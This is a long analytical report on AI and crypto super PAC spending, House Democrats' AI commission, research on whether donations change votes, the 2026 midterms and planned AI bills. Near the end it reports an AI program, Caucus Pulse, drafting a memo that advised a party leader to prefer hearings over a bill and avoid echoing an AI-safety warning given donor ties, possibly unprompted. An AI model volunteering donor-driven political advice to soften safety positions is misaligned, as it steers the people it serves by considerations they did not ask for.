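Goldstein's case is stronger for Gottheimer and Lofgren if contributions from executives and investors count, as he writes they should. Among the ten Democrats in the table, Torres received the most in direct contributions from the industry, followed by Gottheimer and Lofgren. Lofgren would still rank third at the lower figure of $57,000. Lieu received $43,300, close to Whitesides's total.

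Some Democrats outside the commission raised at least as much from industry donors. Pete Aguilar of California, the chair of the House Democratic Caucus, had received $110,000 from them by June, according to Citation Needed, although no crypto or AI super PAC had spent anything on him. Gottheimer had received $70,300 by then. Donors may simply give more to members of Congress with influence in the party, and Gottheimer has a national fundraising operation.

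As a share of fundraising, the June figures look modest:

- Aguilar had raised $4.19 million, 2.6% of it from industry donors.
- Gottheimer had raised $3.47 million, 2.0% of it from industry donors.
- Lieu had raised $1.49 million, 1.5% of it from industry donors.
- Correa had raised $1.07 million, 1.3% of it from industry donors, according to Citation Needed.
- Janelle Bynum of Oregon had raised $3.13 million, 0.9% of it from industry donors, according to Citation Needed.
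- Mike Thompson of California had raised $3.48 million, 0.4% of it from industry donors, according to Citation Needed.

Gottheimer and Lieu relied on the industry somewhat more than some of these colleagues and less than the chair of their caucus, though the colleagues compared here aren't a representative sample of House Democrats.

Gottheimer's campaign could have managed without any of this money. The New Jersey Globe reported that it raised $1,004,716 in the first quarter of 2026 and had $11.2 million in the bank. The $105,100 he received from the industry over the whole cycle is less than 1% of that balance. A donor who gave him $7,000 might still have gained some goodwill.

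The figures support a narrower version of Goldstein's claim. Foushee received unusually large help from an AI super PAC, and Gottheimer and Lofgren received more direct contributions than most of the colleagues compared here. The support Lieu received was fairly ordinary for a California Democrat interested in technology. The super PAC records don't support the claim about Pallone, so it would need other evidence.

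### From what members received to what donors wanted

Goldstein can safely infer that Leading the Future and Public First spend money to influence AI policy, because both say they exist to do that. It is harder to show that donors chose these particular Democrats in order to influence the party's plan.

Foushee's case is the best evidence that commission posts influenced super PAC spending. Jobs and Democracy PAC devoted 90% of its independent expenditures to Bores and Foushee, and its ads for Foushee began about ten weeks after she became a co-chair of the commission. Her new post very likely played a part in the PAC's decision to support her, though the PAC may also have had other reasons, such as her position on data centers.

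In a video before the PAC entered the race, Foushee herself objected that an out-of-state PAC was "spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to unseat me", according to INDY Week. Her statement that no contribution had ever influenced her vote also came months before Goldstein's article. She and Goldstein could both be right, because she was answering a question about her own conduct, while he was writing about the purpose of the people spending the money.

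The half a million dollars in late super PAC support for Gottheimer also looks more like an effort to please him than to win the seat. His Republican opponent, Sean Kirrane, had raised only $40,400 by June, and White's page listed the district as solidly Democratic. If a crypto super PAC spent the money, though, it more likely wanted help with cryptocurrency law than with the commission's framework.

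Leading the Future's spending fits Goldstein's inference less well. Its Republican arm spent $400,130 supporting Jay Obernolte, whose draft law the commission's three co-chairs rejected in June. Its Democratic arm spent $374,318 supporting Steven Horsford, a co-chair of the Labor Caucus who had signed the letter urging the commission to oppose preemption. A network trying to steer the Democrats' plan through campaign spending would have had good reason to support the people writing it, but Leading the Future instead supported a member lobbying them against preemption.

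Pallone was the most obvious recipient for super PAC money because he might become the next chair of Energy and Commerce. If the super PACs had chosen recipients based only on their power over AI legislation, he should have received some.

Goldstein also doesn't say whether donors wanted to "shape" the party's response toward weaker or stronger rules. The largest sum by far came from Public First's network, which asks for stronger rules, though readers of a headline about industry super PACs would probably assume that the donors wanted weaker ones.

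## Does campaign money change what lawmakers do?

The donors' money could affect the party's AI plan only by changing what politicians did. It could decide who won an election, get donors a hearing with the people writing the plan, or make other Democrats afraid of becoming the next target.

If campaign money worked by deciding who won, it should have gone to commission members in close races, but only Foushee was in one. Even if she had lost in March 2026, she would have stayed in the House until January 2027 and could have kept co-chairing the commission until its framework was due. The ads for her therefore had little effect on who wrote the plan in 2026, though they may have changed who would vote on an AI law in 2027.

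If money bought access, donors should have had more meetings with the co-chairs than groups that gave nothing, and the framework should contain things the donors asked for. The members' calendars would be the best evidence, since the co-chairs have not named the companies they met in California.

Deterrence is harder to detect because it can influence members who received no money. Pallone could have feared an AI super PAC as much as anyone, and no donor record would show it. Frightened members would probably avoid positions like those that made Bores a target and keep their statements vague. The co-chairs' June statement on the Obernolte–Trahan draft was vague, but frightened members could have said nothing.

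### Donors give to politicians who already agree with them

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of campaign money is reverse causation, because a lawmaker's record may attract donations rather than result from them. For example, Lofgren opposed a package of antitrust bills in 2021. A technology executive who liked that might give her $3,500, and she might then oppose a similar bill. Records would show a donation followed by a vote that helped the donor, even though the donation hadn't affected the vote.

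Comparing the votes of lawmakers who did and didn't receive money can also understate its effect. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, consider donors who give nothing to their reliable allies and instead give to lawmakers whose support is in doubt. The money might win over some of these lawmakers, but as a group they could still vote against the donors more often than the allies do, which would make the money look useless.

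Leading the Future seems to have supported politicians on both sides of preemption, such as Obernolte, who favored it, and Horsford, who opposed it. Simply comparing the votes of members it helped with the votes of members it didn't would therefore reveal little about its influence.

### Contributions and roll-call votes

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and congressional votes. Some early studies had found large associations, for example on the minimum wage and trucking deregulation. But in three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

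They then ran their own analysis, using the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members from 1978 to 1994. The Chamber picked 12 to 20 bills in each Congress and scored each member from 0 to 100 based on how often they voted its way. When the analysis controlled only for a member's party and the district's politics, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved the score by at most 2 points. An extra $50,000 from labor PACs moved it by 6 points. Replacing a district's representative with one from the other party moved it by more than 30 points.

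Even those small effects could reflect reverse causation, so the three economists and political scientists tried two stricter methods.

The first compared each member's votes only with his or her own votes in other years, to see whether they changed when the money did. A lawmaker who has always been friendly to business therefore can't distort the comparison. The estimated effects of money on votes were tiny and statistically insignificant.

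The second method, instrumental variables, uses only the part of a member's contributions that comes from something other than the member's votes. For example, incumbents raise more money from everyone when they face a strong opponent or sit on a powerful committee, such as Pallone's Energy and Commerce. This method also shrank the estimated effects, and the effect of corporate money turned negative. It assumes that a hard race or a powerful committee seat doesn't itself change how a member votes, which is debatable.

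This is good evidence that a PAC check does not simply buy a vote, but it is less reassuring about the commission. Comparing members with themselves cannot detect influence that never varies. If a company supports a member steadily for twenty years and the member votes its way throughout, those votes will appear to reflect the member's own beliefs. More importantly, Ansolabehere and colleagues studied votes in Congress, whereas the commission decides what goes into a proposal. A company could gain a great deal from a definition or an exemption that the House never votes on separately.

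PACs made only about $20 million of independent expenditures in the 2000 elections. The two AI networks spent about three times that in the 2026 cycle, before adjusting for inflation. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that giving to campaigns is mostly a form of political participation, more like giving to charity than like investing. That is convincing for the average individual donor in 2000, who gave about $115, and even for the 94 top executives in their sample, who gave an average of $7,500 in the 1997–98 cycle. It is harder to apply to Marc Andreessen, who gave Leading the Future more than 3,000 times that average and whose firm invests in AI.

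Their title refers to a puzzle the economist Gordon Tullock posed in 1972. If money could buy government decisions, companies should be spending far more, because those decisions are worth so much to them. One earlier estimate implied that $192,000 in sugar industry contributions saved the industry's subsidy in a 1985 House vote, turning a 203–210 defeat into a 267–146 win. By 1989, sugar producers and processors were gaining about $1.1 billion a year from consumers. Ansolabehere and colleagues doubted that such returns could be typical, because other companies would have rushed to get them.

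The puzzle also applies to AI. The Campaign Legal Center counts $180 million in gifts, which is about 0.01% of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. The center puts each company's value at close to $1 trillion. The industry could afford to give much more, so its donors presumably don't believe that each extra million reliably buys policy.

### Do donors get better meetings?

Kalla and Broockman used an experiment to avoid reverse causation. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, sought support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked the offices of 191 House representatives, all from one party and none yet a cosponsor, to meet with about a dozen of the group's local members. All of these local members had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices about the donations.

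The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, seniority and districts, then picked one from each group at random. CREDO Action's emails described the visitors as "active political donors" to that office and as "concerned constituents" to the other two. The rest of the request was the same, and CREDO Action followed a script when an office replied.

| Meeting offered with | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
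|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The offices that heard about the donations were chosen at random, so existing sympathies can't explain the difference. If the word "donors" had no effect, a difference at least this large in access to senior staff would occur less than 1% of the time. For members of Congress the figure was 7%, so that result is less certain.

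The percentages come from small numbers, 8 of 64 offices (12.5%) and 3 of 127 (2.4%), so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger than fivefold. The experiment also varied only what the offices knew, not whether anyone had given money, and some staff may have read "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. A later experiment, which sent public-records requests to municipalities in five states, did not find that donors got better treatment, although the law requires municipalities to answer such requests, while lawmakers' offices can decline a meeting.

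Access also does not necessarily change policy. Only nine members cosponsored the chemical bill during the experiment, and the proportion was the same in offices that heard "donors" as in those that heard "constituents". Kalla and Broockman consider nine too few to draw any conclusion about legislation.

In a shorter summary of the experiment, Kalla and Broockman argue that if ordinary people who call themselves donors get a better hearing, big donors must get one far more easily. That is plausible, but leaders of the AI industry can get meetings for other reasons. Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei help run companies that Congress wants to regulate, so they could probably see any of the commission's members without giving anything. Donations may therefore add little to their access.

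Campaign money could still affect whom lawmakers don't see, since their time for meetings is limited. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a nonprofit that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, said in Michigan Public's NPR story that such spending "really helps shape who is at the table" when lawmakers write new legislation. That is the most relevant worry about a commission whose job was to consult people and draft a framework, though its co-chairs did meet labor experts.

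### Fairshake and the stablecoin law

The crypto industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, is the closest precedent for the AI networks. It spent more than $133 million on the 2024 elections, nearly twice as much on Republicans as on Democrats. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Leading the Future hoped to repeat Fairshake's success in defeating crypto skeptics and supporting candidates who later helped pass crypto-friendly rules.

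Some of the same people worked on both the crypto and AI campaigns. Josh Vlasto, who speaks for both networks, once worked for the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer (Fortune, 2025). His partner at Leading the Future, Zac Moffatt, runs the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces the AI campaign's tactics and staff to the earlier crypto campaign, in which Targeted Victory had a leading part.

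Crypto companies got a law they wanted, the GENIUS Act, within nine months of the 2024 election. It set federal rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar in cash or other low-risk assets for every dollar of tokens. Critics thought the law's consumer protections were too weak, but it gave companies a clear legal basis for selling stablecoins.

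The GENIUS Act, a stablecoin bill, needed Democratic votes because Republicans didn't have the 60 required to overcome a Senate filibuster. It failed to advance in early May 2025. Opposition had grown after President Trump's crypto business released its own stablecoin, according to White's *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate*. Two weeks later, 16 Democrats helped it advance, as The Intercept's *Senate Dems Hand Trump a Win by Backing Stablecoin Bill* (2025) reported. It passed the Senate 68–30 in June with 18 Democratic votes. In July, 102 House Democrats voted for it, according to Manatt's *GENIUS Act Passes Congress; Big Bipartisan Support for Digital Asset Regulation* (2025), and Trump signed it the next day.

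Two Democrats who had each received about $10 million in support from crypto super PACs voted for the final Senate bill. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan admitted it "wasn't perfect" but called it a "good-faith, bipartisan start", according to Fortune (2025). White's *GENIUS Act (stablecoin bill) has passed the Senate* reports that Ruben Gallego of Arizona opposed the bill in early May and supported it in June.

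Money alone doesn't explain why Gallego changed his vote, because the industry had already helped him when he voted no. Negotiations over the text might explain it, and so might pressure from an industry he wanted to keep on his side. Money alone doesn't explain the votes of Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware either. She opposed the bill in early May, helped it advance two weeks later and then voted against it in June.

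Many of the bill's supporters probably already agreed with the industry. In 2024, eleven members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted to overturn accounting guidance that crypto companies disliked, according to Diehl's *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*. They included Cory Booker and John Hickenlooper, who both voted for the GENIUS Act a year later. The 2024 vote came before the November election in which Fairshake spent heavily, but after Fairshake had attacked Katie Porter in that year's California primary, so it is hard to tell whether the senators acted out of agreement or fear.

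The bill's Republican sponsor, Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, received $98,000 from crypto executives in 2023 and 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill*. The headline's "buys" is too strong, because the executives would want to keep a senator in office if he was already willing to write the industry's bill.

House Democrats' other votes on 17 July also suggest that a bill's contents mattered. According to Common Dreams (2025), 102 of them supported the stablecoin law, 78 supported the CLARITY Act (a broader law on crypto markets), and two voted to ban a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. Fairshake's past spending was the same for all three votes. Isolating its effect would require comparing Democrats it supported with others who had similar districts and similar earlier views on crypto.

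There is also reason to doubt that AI companies can repeat what crypto companies did. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Fairshake promoted a product only a small minority of Americans owned, whereas AI was angering people in both parties. On 1 July 2025, two weeks after passing the stablecoin bill, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. The 99 included Ted Cruz, the ban's chief sponsor.

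That vote shows that senators had strong reasons to oppose preemption before Leading the Future existed, but not how they would behave under threat from its ads. AI donors also face a rival network with tens of millions of dollars to defend the politicians they attack, which crypto donors largely did not.

### Candidates who avoided the subject

A super PAC might influence hundreds of candidates by attacking one. Researchers could miss this, and Kalla and Broockman borrow a comparison to explain why. If police counted only the robberies in which someone fired a gun, they would conclude that guns hardly helped robbers. Similarly, a lawmaker may do what a donor wants to keep the donor from funding an opponent, even if the donor never gives money to anyone.

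Some evidence suggests that this happened with AI. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that party strategists advised Democrats running in 2026 not to antagonize pro-AI groups. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser who leads policy at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, described a "chilling effect" on campaigns. He saw little benefit in risking $20 million of hostile spending and said that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing".

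The complaint had spread by September. Common Dreams' 'F*ck the Consultants' (2026) quoted a critic who thought it "wild" that candidates were avoiding such an important issue "for fear of unleashing attack ads".

Wilkins considered this advice foolish because regulating AI was popular. He cited an Ipsos poll in which 63% of Americans wanted a stronger federal role. But a popular position on AI doesn't protect a candidate whose opponents run ads about something else, as Bores's did. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online ad campaigns. It found ads funded by AI super PACs that praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA" and the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". When super PACs choose whatever message suits the district and candidates keep quiet about AI, voters have little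 chance to reward anyone for a popular AI policy.

Democrats may have feared industry spending more than they needed to. Even against Bores, Leading the Future spent well short of $20 million. The evidence that Democrats kept quiet comes mostly from advisers and critics, rather than from candidates who said they had dropped a position. Some may have kept quiet because voters were asking about prices, or because their party had no agreed AI policy to defend.

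Prominent Democrats were publicly addressing the risks of AI. In the week Goldstein's article appeared, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to speed up a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies and "kill switches" (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania gave a speech on AI risk. Senator Jon Ossoff, who was running for reelection in Georgia, which Trump had won, told a rally that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and seek an international treaty.

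By late October a Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, was planning $4 million in ads against four House Republicans in swing districts. The ads criticized them for voting in 2025 for the budget bill that would have blocked state AI rules, as Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*. The group's polls found that voters in those districts trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points.

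Deterrence did not silence the party, but it may have worked on some candidates. Newsom, Shapiro and Ossoff are nationally known and can raise money to answer an attack, while a first-time House candidate usually can't. Criticizing Republicans for a vote in 2025 was also safer than promising a specific law that AI companies would dislike. The commission's co-chairs, who hold safe or fairly safe seats, fall somewhere in between. Lieu and Foushee publicly demanded action in September, but the commission had still not committed to a text.

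### An influence operation, or supporting people you agree with?

The Campaign Legal Center made the strongest claim about the money's influence in its 29 September report. It argues that a tiny group of companies, executives and investors is trying to buy influence while governments decide how to regulate them. It groups AI with the oil, pharmaceutical and crypto industries, and says corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for" while the public's concerns come second. It also says AI companies clearly gained influence over policy after spending on Trump's incoming administration, and have now turned to Congress.

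The Center is right about the donors' aim, which they hardly hide, but too confident about the results. Research on votes offers little evidence that contributions buy policy. The Center also treats donors who want opposite things from a federal law as one industry. In New York's 12th District, much of the money they spent went to countering each other's ads.

The Center's concern about the public's voice is more persuasive on issues where the donors' interests align. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and neither big AI network has taken up the opponents' cause.

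Leading the Future told Axios that it was building "a broad coalition of policymakers" for its national framework. At its launch it said it wanted to create "enduring infrastructure and momentum", not just win elections, which amounts to saying openly that it seeks lasting influence. Vlasto justified this to Weigel by asking whether Americans would rather have the United States or China control AI.

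Anthropic presents its gifts to Public First Action as a counterweight. When it announced the first gift in February, it said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that few organizations were working on the other side. By July it was arguing, in its second announcement, that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Those powers would apply to Anthropic too, so it is not simply buying lighter regulation. But each network can cite the other's spending as a reason to raise more, and candidates who want help from neither still have to run in the same elections.

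Donors can also argue that the law allows them to support candidates they agree with, as unions and environmental groups do. If Foushee already held the views that Public First liked, then its ads didn't corrupt her. This kind of reverse causation, in which a politician's views attract the money, also makes it harder for researchers to measure whether money changes what lawmakers do.

The money could still have had an effect, because helping a like-minded lawmaker survive a close primary can change policy without changing anyone's mind. Whether that is objectionable depends less on the lawmaker's honesty than on whether a few very rich people should have so much more say than other citizens in who holds office.

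The Center proposes better disclosure, stricter and better-enforced rules to keep super PACs independent of campaigns, and an end to the legal framework that permits unlimited spending. Disclosure would help voters find out who funds Public First Action, for instance, but it would do little to prevent deterrence, since a network that wants to frighten candidates has little reason to hide its name from them. Stricter coordination rules could stop campaigns from posting instructions for super PACs, as Foushee's campaign did, but a super PAC can guess what a candidate needs without them.

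Only the third proposal would limit the sums. It would require the Supreme Court to reverse itself or the country to amend the Constitution. A bill to abolish super PACs, like the one Sanders introduced, would probably not survive in court while *Citizens United* stands.

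## After the report: the midterms and the new Democratic majority

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, so they will soon be able to act on the AI plan Goldstein wrote about. When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, they will control the committees and subpoena power, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) noted in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

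### How the AI money fared

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to White's tracker. More than a quarter of that went to the Bores primary in June.

The candidate they spent the most on in a competitive general election race lost. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, as Stan reported. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most of the Republicans either AI network had supported also lost.

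Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans did badly almost everywhere, so a Republican's loss doesn't show that a network's support caused it. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times opinion piece by two organizers from the advocacy group Make the Road Action, has the same weakness. It lists defeated Republicans, including Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who had taken money from technology executives, but many of them might have lost without it.

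One of its examples is more telling because a swing between the parties can't explain it. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed, lost to a progressive. But Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, hadn't spent anything on him, so his loss is better evidence of the value of the endorsement than of the ads.

Better evidence shows that voters disliked what the industry was building. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, where candidates' party labels could not affect the result. In an NBC News Election Day poll, almost a quarter of voters said AI and data centers were crucial to their choice for Congress, and another third called them a major factor, according to Mesa (2026) in Newsweek's *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*. Those voters favored Democrats by 64% to 34%. Some of them would have voted Democratic anyway, so the 30-point gap overstates how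 many votes the issue changed.

### Why spend money in safe seats?

Five days before the election, Sledge reported in The Intercept that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to a summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Five percent of roughly $60 million is about $3 million.

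The final share was probably a little higher, because the South Carolina money alone was 6% of the $79 million. Some of it may have arrived after Sledge's analysis, or he may have classified the race or the committees differently. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED reporting that Stan cited.

An ad for a candidate who is certain to win can't change who sits in Congress, so its most likely purpose, as in the primaries, is to gain the candidate's goodwill. The spending also adds to a network's record of backing winners, which could make its support look more valuable, and its opposition more dangerous, than it is.

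Think Big's reported spending included nothing for Pallone or Lofgren, who were in line to lead the two committees that had received the FRONTIER Act. That is odd if Leading the Future mainly wanted goodwill from powerful Democrats. Gottheimer did get super PAC help in his safe seat, but White's figures don't show whether it came from an AI group or a crypto one.

There are other possible explanations:

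- **Public hostility.** Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The In These Times piece says Leading the Future pulled back in the final weeks because it feared its support would hurt candidates.
- **Relations with both parties.** Helping a Democrat beat a Republican, or the reverse, makes enemies in a party whose votes the network may need later. In a safe seat it can support the winner without affecting control of Congress.
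- **Saving for 2028.** Money in the bank can still worry politicians who might become targets.

Lack of money is not a good explanation. Axios reported in July that Leading the Future had $31 million ready for the midterms. It had $34 million in late October and finished with just over $20 million.

The South Carolina race weakens the second explanation, since the network's allies openly took a side in a contest that could have affected control of the Senate. Public hostility fits the timing best, because the networks were willing to fight competitive primaries in the spring and retreated as anger about data centers grew. In October, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

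Crypto groups did not pull back in the same way. White counted $112 million in crypto and AI super PAC money for general elections, of which $92.4 million went to competitive races. AI super PACs accounted for at most about $28 million after the primaries, so crypto groups must have supplied most of the money in those races. Leading the Future had copied Fairshake's structure, but by autumn it was no longer as willing as Fairshake to contest close seats.

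### The commission's members and the new majority

Gottheimer beat Sean Kirrane in New Jersey's 5th District. Lofgren appears to have won too, because three days after the election she was seeking the chair of the House Science Committee, which only a returning member could do. Foushee, Lieu and Pallone were also strong favorites to win, since they were defending safe or fairly safe seats in a very good year for Democrats.

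On 18 November, House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11. The full House elects the speaker in January, but as the majority party's nominee he was expected to win. As speaker, Jeffries, who had created the commission, would have a large say in which AI bills reached the floor.

### The AI bills planned for January 2027

Within three days of the election, Democrats were describing the AI bills they wanted to pass. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the fullest account. Lori Trahan had the most definite plans. Her deputy chief of staff said she would push one bill requiring independent experts to test leading AI models against safety standards, and another clarifying that companies can be held responsible when their systems act harmfully.

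Senator Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, said he would prioritize protecting consumers from higher electricity costs caused by data centers. Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI developers. Neither idea was yet a bill with a named sponsor.

The table compares these proposals with what the two super PAC networks say they want. The networks had not taken positions on the new bills, so the last two columns are inferences from their stated aims and their donors' interests.

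| Proposal | Main advocate | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety tests for leading models | Trahan | Likely to want lighter duties, and preemption in return | Close to what it asks for |
| Liability for harm caused by AI systems | Trahan | Conflicts with its preference for light regulation | Compatible with stronger safeguards, but not a main demand |
| Protection from data centers' electricity costs | Schumer | Could raise costs for companies its donors run or invest in | Outside its main aims, and could raise Anthropic's costs |
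| An independent agency to police developers | El-Sayed | Much more regulation than it wants | Further than its main published demands |

Trahan's testing bill would therefore please Public First and probably worry Leading the Future. Democrats could disagree with both networks about electricity, because Anthropic and OpenAI both need data centers.

None of these descriptions settles whether federal law would override state laws, the issue that most clearly divides the networks. Trahan's June draft would have preempted some state laws for three years, and her later FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption. That bill will expire with the old Congress, so she will have to decide again how much state law to preempt. Leading the Future might accept mandatory testing if the bill also blocked stricter state rules, but that provision might turn Public First against the bill.

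Lofgren said Democrats would develop "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", a statement either network could support. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator, wanted "very strong action" on AI, according to Lotz (2026) in Axios' *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*.

Trahan may struggle to win support within her own party. The New Democrat Coalition had 114 members before the election, making it the largest ideological group of House Democrats, and expected to grow. In its innovation agenda, the coalition rejects licensing and registration for AI developers and calls for "voluntary collaboration with industry and developers" on safety, as Shaw (2026) reported in *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech*. It prefers to penalize harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, while allowing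 case-by-case exceptions for models that are themselves dangerous. Trahan could use those exceptions to try to win over New Democrats, but a compulsory test goes well beyond voluntary collaboration. Foushee had helped write the agenda, and the commission would have to reconcile it with Trahan's approach or choose between them.

The industry was also asking for safety standards. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) described a request from Chamber of Progress, the trade group whose backers include Google, OpenAI and Coinbase. The group also wanted more attention to consumer protection and to access to the benefits of technology. By November, a politician could call for AI safety standards without upsetting much of the industry, though it might still object to strict ones.

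### Trump's veto and the power to investigate

President Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and he could veto any bill that Democrats passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the Senate and, if every House member votes, 290 votes in the House. The vote to nominate Jeffries had 262 participants, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, still thought "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate". He said a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, or Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year. Investors seemed to take the possibility seriously, since technology shares fell sharply two days after the election. Reuters attributed the fall partly to fear of the new Congress and partly to doubts about whether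 AI spending would pay off.

Trahan argued in an essay for Transformer, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), that voters had backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats could not put them off until 2028 to wait for a new president.

The new majority could investigate AI companies without Trump's signature. In October, Lofgren and other senior Democrats on House committees had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security practices and about times when their AI tools had done things the designers did not intend. The companies could decline to answer members of the minority, but from January Democrats would be able to issue subpoenas. Greg Casar, the chair of the Progressive Caucus, wanted AI executives to testify under oath.

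Hearings could build support for a law or replace one. A Democrat who didn't want to offend donors could question a chief executive on television and never vote on a liability rule. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which was happening, because a party that expects Trump to veto its bills has a good reason to concentrate on hearings either way.

### No public framework from the commission

In June, Lieu told Roll Call that the commission would propose a framework to Jeffries by the end of the year. By early December there was no public sign of one, though the co-chairs could still meet the deadline by giving it to Jeffries without publishing it.

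The Reuters story on the coming bills doesn't mention the commission. Lofgren is the only one of the commission's five leaders who appears in the story, and she was speaking as a candidate for a committee chair. This is some evidence that the initiative had moved to individual lawmakers, although the commission might still decide which of their bills the leadership supports.

The commission's role in 2027 was also unclear. Jeffries created it when Democrats were in the minority and had few other ways to prepare a law. In the majority, committee chairs have their own staff and can hold hearings and move bills, so a party commission is less useful. If Lofgren chairs the Science Committee and Pallone chairs Energy and Commerce, they will have more control over AI legislation than they had through the commission. Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer depend on the commission more, because their influence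 over the party's plan came mainly from being co-chairs.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* for a special committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop new AI systems. The commission could not do that job because it has no senators, no Republicans and no formal powers.

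### Caucus Pulse

The day after the nomination, the Washington Sun reported that a member of Jeffries's staff had built an AI program to follow what House Democrats were saying. The Sun had found the code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The staffer called the program Caucus Pulse and built it largely with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The code described the program's user as a "research analyst in the House Democratic Leader’s research and writing shop", according to Walker (2026) in Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*.

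The program paid the social media company X to download posts from hundreds of accounts, mostly those of House members and journalists. It went through 114,647 posts in about six weeks. It tracked the caucus's factions, flagged racist attacks on Jeffries, recorded which members had defended him and drafted lines for him to use against Republicans.

Most of this was ordinary political research done faster. A September memo from the program drew more attention. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Caucus Pulse recommended that Jeffries pursue "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". According to Mesa's summary of the Sun's report, it also suggested that he avoid echoing Coxon's concerns, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats.

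Christie Stephenson, a spokesperson for Jeffries, said Jeffries did not know about the program and never used its material. She called it "a short-lived experiment with AI in a personal capacity" and said the staffer had used no official resources. The office also said the House permits staff to use AI to collate public information.

If that account is true, the memo is not evidence of how Jeffries made decisions. His public statements are also hard to reconcile with the advice. He had told ABC News that same month that Congress needed to "act urgently", and he later described Trump's voluntary safety pact with AI companies as "entirely unenforceable". The advice about hearings resembles what Democrats planned after the election, but they also planned bills, and a party facing a veto would have thought of hearings without a computer program's advice.

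The memo is also weak evidence of the staffer's own views, because a language model can produce a plausible political calculation that its user never asked for and doesn't share. The staffer's instructions would help explain the memo. If the staffer told the program to consider donors, the memo would show that someone in the leader's office thought donations should affect what Jeffries said about AI safety. If the program mentioned donors without being asked to, it may only have been repeating a common assumption about politicians.

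The staffer used Claude to build the program, but the published accounts don't establish that the memo's advice was biased to protect Anthropic, which makes Claude. The advice seems like ordinary caution about donors, and another company's model might have produced the same thing. Running the same instructions through several models would be a fair test.

The memo's premise was also imprecise. Because Anthropic's own money was subject to limits, "donations to Democrats" would more accurately describe gifts from its employees.

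The episode shows how worry about donors can reach a politician's office without any donor asking for anything. Advice of this kind does not appear in public records of contributions and votes, and in this case it became known only because the code was public.

### Technology executives' gifts to Jeffries

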